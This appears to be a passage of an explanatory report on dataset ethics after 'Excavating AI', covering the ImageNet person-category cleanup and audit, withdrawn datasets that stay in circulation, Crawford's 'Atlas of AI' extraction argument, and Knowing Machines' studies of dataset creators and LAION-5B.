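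In March 2021 the team told the technology news site VentureBeat that it planned to replace the unblurred version. Three years later Luccioni and Crawford reported that the website was offering both.

The blurring led to another dispute about credit. In a March 2021 blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Prabhu and Birhane complained that the team had left out critical work that "might well have led to these corrective measures". They urged the team to cite its critics, including the makers of ImageNet Roulette. The team added a citation of Prabhu and Birhane to the final paper. But an update on the team's website, dated 13 October 2019, already lists face blurring as part of the work. That was eight months before Prabhu and Birhane published and a month after ImageNet Roulette became popular, so, judging by the dates, the artwork could more easily have influenced the blurring than the filtering.

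### What the audit found

Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and Crawford examined the 2021 version to see what remained. Crawford had already said that deleting offensive terms would not be enough, so she was not a neutral judge, but other people can check the counts.

The audit found that 25,593 images from 1,424 of the old labels were still in the dataset under other labels. Some photographs had been in several categories, so when the team deleted one category, the copies in surviving categories stayed. Pictures of a "songstress" remained, harmlessly, under "singer", but some from "cover girl" remained under "G-string" and some from "lover" under "bosom". Deleting a label mostly deals with the complaint that ImageNet insulted people, but not with the complaint that nobody asked their permission. The 25,593 images are still there without it, as are those of the other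 13 million that show people.

Luccioni and Crawford also object to many of the 158 surviving categories. "Model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic, and "sleeper" includes people photographed without their knowledge on trains and in parks. They ask how anyone could have considered such images safe. But the graduate students assessed words, not images as Luccioni and Crawford write, and "model" and "sleeper" are inoffensive words. The safety test therefore never covered the pictures, which is a more serious fault than bad judgement by 12 students would be.

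### Which version do models use?

Developers often start from a pretrained model, a network someone else trained on a large dataset, and adapt it to their own task with far fewer examples. An old version of ImageNet can therefore stay in use for years through the models trained on it.

Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in timm, a large library of pretrained vision models. Only one, MViTv2, used the cleaned 2021 version of ImageNet. Another 24 used the official 2011 version, which was no longer on ImageNet's website, and two used a trimmed version by other researchers. The remaining 38 used versions kept by Google (32) or Microsoft (6). The figure of one in 65 slightly overstates the neglect, because 45 of the models were older than the cleaned version. But even among the 20 trained after its release, only one (5%) used it.

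The audit counted versions but did not test how the models behaved. Developers normally replace a pretrained model's list of outputs when they adapt it, so a model trained on the 2011 version will not label anyone a "wrongdoer" after adaptation. Subtler associations might remain. Luccioni and Crawford acknowledge that the audit also couldn't establish how many commercial systems use ImageNet.

More recent papers suggest that little has changed, though they are individual cases, not a new count. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025) describes new models pretrained on about 16 million images in 22,000 categories. Those figures don't quite match either official version, but they are closer to the uncleaned one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, a study of ImageNet's labels published in August 2026, uses EVA-02 because it was the best model on timm's leaderboard for the challenge subset.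 The 2024 audit lists the EVA-02 models among those trained on the 2011 version. Two other papers from the second half of 2026, *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* and *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, include Google's 2020 Vision Transformer, which the company trained on its own uncleaned copy.

Both of those papers also use newer models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the web, so ImageNet's person categories matter less to the field than they did. The challenge subset of 1,000 categories is still commonly used. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls networks pretrained on it "the default starting point in practice" and refers to the subset as "the full ImageNet dataset".

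### Does deletion destroy evidence?

Crawford and Paglen had expected old copies to stay in use. The essay's "Missing Persons" section describes how several datasets disappeared in 2019, after research by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and an investigation by the Financial Times. Duke University took down Duke MTMC, a dataset of surveillance footage of its students. The dataset's makers had broken the terms of their ethics approval. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb, which held about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, including Shoshana Zuboff and other critics of surveillance. A spokesperson said only that "the research challenge is over".

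Crawford and Paglen agree that removal deals with the most obvious violations of privacy. But they worry that people had already downloaded these datasets countless times and built them into working systems. Once the originals are gone, an outsider who finds a bias in such a system can no longer examine the pictures and labels that may have caused it.

They were right about the copies. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that Duke MTMC and datasets derived from it were still free to download after the university withdrew it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports the same of MS-Celeb, which people were sharing on the site Academic Torrents. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), researchers went on using withdrawn datasets in hundreds of published papers. That figure comes from the research behind *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*,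 which examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite Duke MTMC, MS-Celeb or another dataset of faces. The paper also notes that withdrawing a dataset doesn't reach the models and new datasets that people make from it.

Withdrawing the pictures is still worthwhile. The women whom Prabhu and Birhane could name from their pictures were at risk of blackmail, and every official download would have spread those pictures further. A determined researcher can find a copy elsewhere, but a student who downloads the dataset from its official page will not get the deleted pictures. The people in them also have a stronger claim than future historians do, because they never agreed to be in the dataset.

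In ImageNet's case, the deletions removed some evidence, but less than the essay suggests. The team published the identifying number of every category it marked unsafe, and anyone can look these up in WordNet, so the list of words survives. The pictures matter more, because nobody could tell from the word "snob" alone that workers applied it to a pregnant woman asleep on a plane. Crawford and Paglen could show this because they had made a backup before most of the deletions, so they too were keeping photographs of people who had never given permission.

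An archive that kept the pictures off the open web but gave researchers conditional access would protect most of what each side cares about. The essay leaves the design of such access as "a topic for further work". Crawford and Luccioni later helped write a framework for withdrawing datasets.

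## How did "Atlas of AI" and Knowing Machines build on this work?

Crawford and Paglen raised the question of consent in "Excavating AI", but most of the essay is about what labels mean. In "Atlas of AI", Crawford wrote much more about who takes the data and who profits from it.

### Minerals, labour and data

*Atlas of AI* (Crawford, 2021) calls AI "an extractive industry". Crawford means that companies can build it only by taking minerals and energy from the earth, cheap labour from workers and data from nearly everyone, all on a very large scale.

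She had already used this scheme in *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), an essay and large diagram she made with Vladan Joler, an artist and researcher at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia. It follows Amazon's Echo speaker from mining to disposal and traces the labour and data the device depends on. In the book, Crawford extends the scheme from one product to the whole industry, with a chapter each on earth, labour and data, followed by chapters on classification, emotion recognition and the state. Joler designed the cover and drew the pictures that open the chapters.

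The first chapter of "Atlas of AI" begins at Silver Peak in Nevada, then the only working lithium mine in the United States. Crawford argues that mining has only ever been profitable because mine owners don't pay for the illness, pollution and displacement it causes. She quotes Georgius Agricola, who wrote in 1555 that mining did more harm than its metals were worth.

Crawford's own figures make lithium a poor example of what AI consumes, though. A smartphone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of it, while a Tesla Model S needs 138 pounds. Tesla used an estimated half of the world's lithium hydroxide. Data centres keep lithium batteries for backup power, but the demand came largely from cars. Crawford can include the mine because she uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation" of politics, labour, culture and capital, a definition broad enough to cover almost anything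 a technology company buys.

The labour chapter is closer to ImageNet, whose makers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the pictures. Crawford and Paglen had asked in the essay whether such workers' labels made sense, and in the book Crawford looks at what the workers earn. She cites an International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did this kind of work, in which a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage. She also counts ordinary users as unpaid labour, because people who prove they are human by clicking on every square with a car in it are labelling images for Google.

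### From photograph to infrastructure

The data chapter opens with police mug shots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a course review on HASTAC Commons, police took these photographs to identify people, and engineers then used them to develop face recognition without giving the people or their families any say. Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data* adds that people under arrest couldn't refuse the original photograph either. One NIST collection, the Multiple Encounter Dataset, has pictures that police took before trial, so some of the people may never have been convicted. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*, the FBI supplied the pictures, some of the people are dead, and 47.5% of the photographs are of black people.

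The essay's questions about labels don't help much with this case, because an engineer testing a face-recognition program mainly needs to know which photographs show the same person, and the police recorded that. Crawford objects that engineers stop treating the pictures as personal material and start treating them as infrastructure, something that makes a system run, and assume that a picture's context is irrelevant. "The personal, the social, and the political meanings are all imagined to be neutralized," she writes. With a mug shot, that context includes the arrest and whether the person turned out to be guilty.

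This argument also covers cases that the essay handled badly. Crawford and Paglen had little to say against a correctly labelled photograph of an apple, but a company may be using that photograph without asking or paying the photographer.

In *Ethics at arm's length*, an excerpt from the book on the Goethe-Institut's website, Crawford explains how researchers came to use such material so freely. University ethics boards mostly dealt with medical and psychological experiments, in which a researcher does something to a person. Computer science looked more like applied mathematics, so the boards treated public datasets as a minimal risk and exempted them from review. That made some sense when data was expensive to store and hard to move, but researchers can now combine datasets and reuse them indefinitely. Because of the exemption, they may not need an ethics committee's approval to download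 a million strangers' faces, although they would need it to photograph ten volunteers.

Crawford's example is a program that decides whether a violent crime was gang-related from only the weapon, the number of suspects, the neighbourhood and the location. Its designers trained it on crimes that the Los Angeles police had labelled. At a conference, someone asked what would happen if the program mislabelled a person as a gang member. The presenter said he didn't know how to answer such questions because he was just "a researcher". Crawford then describes CalGang, a database that police across California use. The state auditor reviewed hundreds of its records and found that 23% lacked adequate support. The database listed 42 infants, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being gang members.

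The auditor's findings are about CalGang, and the excerpt doesn't show that the Los Angeles records were equally bad. The example also fits the idea of extraction poorly, because the infants were harmed by a false label rather than by the loss of their data. False labels were already the main subject of the 2019 essay.

### Is data like ore?

Some reviewers have adopted Crawford's vocabulary. The sociologist David Beer took the title of his review, *AI as extraction*, from it, and he praises the book for treating AI's problems in "very material and connected terms". Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI* (2024) repeats the claim that AI comes from extracting human life through data, raw materials and labour, and notes that Crawford questions the popular comparison of data to oil.

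The obvious objection to the term "extraction" is that data, unlike ore, is not used up when a company takes it. When a company copies a holiday photograph from the web, the owner still has it, and many other companies can copy it too. Economists call such goods non-rival. Crawford partly anticipates the objection when she writes that the mining behind AI is "both literal and metaphorical", but she moves quickly between the two senses.

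Her own account of mining contains a good reply. She mainly objects that the owners profit while other people bear the harm, and that can happen without anything running out. An illustrator still has every drawing after a company copies it, but may lose commissions to a program trained on the copies. With photographs of people, the harm is worse because data lasts. A refinery can use a piece of ore only once, but anyone with a copy of a photograph can reuse it for purposes nobody had thought of when it was taken, and the person shown can't get it back.

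The comparison with mining is less helpful for deciding what to do. A landowner can sell ore for a useful sum, but one photograph among billions is worth almost nothing to a developer. If companies paid a billion dollars for a dataset of 5.8 billion pictures, each picture would earn about 17 cents. For most people, a right to refuse would be worth more than a share of the profits. And because one person's use of data doesn't leave less for others, sharing it can benefit many people with little harm to anyone, which is rarely true of mining.

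"Extraction" therefore works best as a criticism of the terms on which people collect data. Knowing Machines uses the word this way in its series on birdwatching and machine learning. "Bird in hand" presents nature observation and citizen science as an alternative to the "extractive and exploitative" approach of big data. Birdwatchers who contribute sightings to a shared project also supply data in bulk, but they have chosen to take part.

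### From spreadsheets to a data lab

In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Crawford traces the project back to her work with Paglen, including ImageNet Roulette. She dates that work to 2017 here, not 2016. She also explains why their manual method stopped working. Looking at every picture in ImageNet for ten seconds each, without a break, would take four and a half years. For LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned pictures that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, it would take 1,584 years.

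Knowing Machines responded by building tools. Its stated aims are to develop ways to investigate training datasets and to study how they come to serve as "ground truth", the answers that developers treat as correct. Joler is a member, as is Sasha Luccioni, who later audited ImageNet with Crawford. Paglen is not on the project's list of current and former members.

The clearest link to the essay is a framework for withdrawing datasets. In 2019, Crawford and Paglen had worried about datasets that disappeared from official websites while copies stayed in use. Luccioni, Crawford and four colleagues first called these "zombie datasets" in a 2021 draft. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, published the following year, proposes that anyone who withdraws a dataset should explain the risks and how to limit the damage, give a timetable, allow appeals and set out what happens afterwards. Conferences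 and journals would check whether new papers used withdrawn data. It also proposes a central repository to archive datasets and record changes to them, to address the problem of access that the essay had left for later.

A framework like this only has an effect if other people adopt it. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) still describes a field without standard ways to retire datasets and tell users that they have been retired.

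Knowing Machines also continued the close inspection of pictures and labels with see:set, a tool that breaks a huge dataset into galleries a person can browse. Christo Buschek, a programmer and data journalist, designed it, and members of the project used it for the nine essays in *9 ways to see a Dataset*. Luccioni wrote about ImageNet, but other essays deal with text from the New York Times, copyright in LAION and the dividing lines between bird species. Three of the nine are about birds or other wildlife. One of these, Hamsini Sridharan's essay on a bird dataset, is subtitled "the instability of categories", so it takes up the doubts about classification in "Excavating AI" in a case where no person is being classified.

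The project also produced a practical guide, *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025), which gives questions to ask at each stage of a dataset's life, from collection to withdrawal. Sarah Ciston wrote the guide, first published in 2023, and Crawford edited it with Mike Ananny, who studies journalism and algorithms at the University of Southern California. It recommends datasheets, which record a dataset's purpose, collection method and suggested uses. Crawford and Paglen's three layers had left this information out.

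### Asking the people who make datasets

Lyons complained that Crawford and Paglen had not consulted the makers of the datasets they criticised. For their 2024 study, Crawford and Will Orr, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, did interview dataset creators. They spoke to 18 of them by video between July and September 2022, for about an hour each.

This may not have been a response to Lyons. In Engelberg Center Live!'s *Dataset Creators*, Crawford says that she and Orr found no major studies centred on creators and wanted to fill the gap. The datasets they name also don't include ImageNet, JAFFE or UTKFace, though they do include YFCC100M, the collection of Flickr photographs from which IBM took Diversity in Faces. "As machine learning people, we wanted to have everything," one of YFCC100M's creators told them.

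Orr and Crawford found four recurring problems: pressure to make datasets bigger, lack of resources, reliance on shortcuts, and uncertainty about who is accountable for the result. One of the creators of IKEA Assembly, a dataset of people assembling furniture, had wanted equal numbers of men and women. Short of time and money, the team kept everything it had already collected, which was mostly men. Creators of large datasets rarely looked at what they had gathered, and a creator of C4, a huge collection of web text, said that at some point a dataset becomes "too large to audit".

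Someone who examined only the finished IKEA dataset could easily have concluded that its makers didn't care about women. The interviews show that they did care but ran short of money, which calls for a different remedy. But creators have reasons to describe their choices favourably, so interviews can't replace inspection. Orr and Crawford also checked documentation and publications. They say their sample is not representative, because two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States and company employees were generally reluctant to talk. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the companies that, in Crawford's account, gain most from extraction.

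### When nobody chooses the labels

Buschek and the artist Jer Thorp examined LAION-5B for the project. In a talk at the Dataharvest journalism conference, Buschek credited Der Spiegel and Paper Trail Media as partners in the investigation. Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm* reported on the resulting visual essay in March 2024.

ImageNet's makers started with words and looked for pictures of them, whereas LAION-5B's developers collected pictures that already had text attached. Buschek and Thorp explain in *Models All The Way Down* that the developers searched Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, for images with "alt text", a description that website owners can add for people who use screen readers. The developers then used CLIP, a neural network from OpenAI, to decide which pairs to keep. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and scores how closely the lists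 point in the same direction. The developers kept pairs that scored above a threshold of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language.

Other people's choices still affect the result, even though this procedure has no taxonomy and no workers deciding whether a stranger is a "snob". Website owners often write alt text to attract search engines, so a picture from an online shop may come with a product name instead of a description. About 155 million pairs came from Pinterest and 140 million from Shopify, a platform for online shops. The threshold matters too, since raising it by just 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, about 16% of the dataset.

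CLIP scores how well a picture matches its caption, so what images contain does affect their selection, and Buschek and Thorp overstate the point when they write that it "plays no role at all". But the score doesn't show whether a picture is private, stolen or illegal. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B.

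LAION's developers set the threshold for this dataset by training a model on samples from Common Crawl and testing it against benchmarks, including ImageNet's challenge subset. Buschek and Thorp call the process circular, because developers use existing models and datasets to choose the data for new ones, and any blind spots can pass from one to the next.

LAION-5B also complicates the comparison with mining, where the company that extracts a resource usually profits from it. LAION, a non-profit, selected the data from another non-profit's archive, published it free of charge and advised against using it in finished products. The makers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion used it anyway. Buschek and Thorp could investigate the dataset only because LAION made it public, whereas OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained CLIP on.

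### Other influences, and the project today

Much of Knowing Machines comes from sources other than "Excavating AI". Ciston's guide takes datasheets from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and draws on the philosopher Sabina Leonelli for the idea that data depends on who uses it and why. Orr and Crawford base their method on laboratory studies, a tradition in which sociologists observe how scientists produce facts. Other researchers were studying the history of datasets too. Emily Denton and colleagues published a critical history of ImageNet in 2021, the same year as *Atlas of AI*.

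The project's legal work comes more from its lawyers than from the essay. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, leads the project with Crawford and Ananny. In 2022 he and Melodi Dincer, a privacy lawyer, filed a brief in a California case against Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition service from photographs it scraped from the web. Schultz has also proposed regulating face recognition through the right of publicity, which gives people some control over commercial uses of their likeness. This work offers a possible legal remedy for the lack of consent, which neither the essay nor the idea of extraction provided.

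Knowing Machines was still active in 2026, when Crawford's website described it as a transatlantic collaboration of scientists, artists and legal scholars under her leadership. The latest event listed on the project's research page is *Calculating Empires* winning a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. *Calculating Empires*, in which Crawford and Joler chart five centuries of technology and power, is closer to *Anatomy of an AI System* than to the work on ImageNet.
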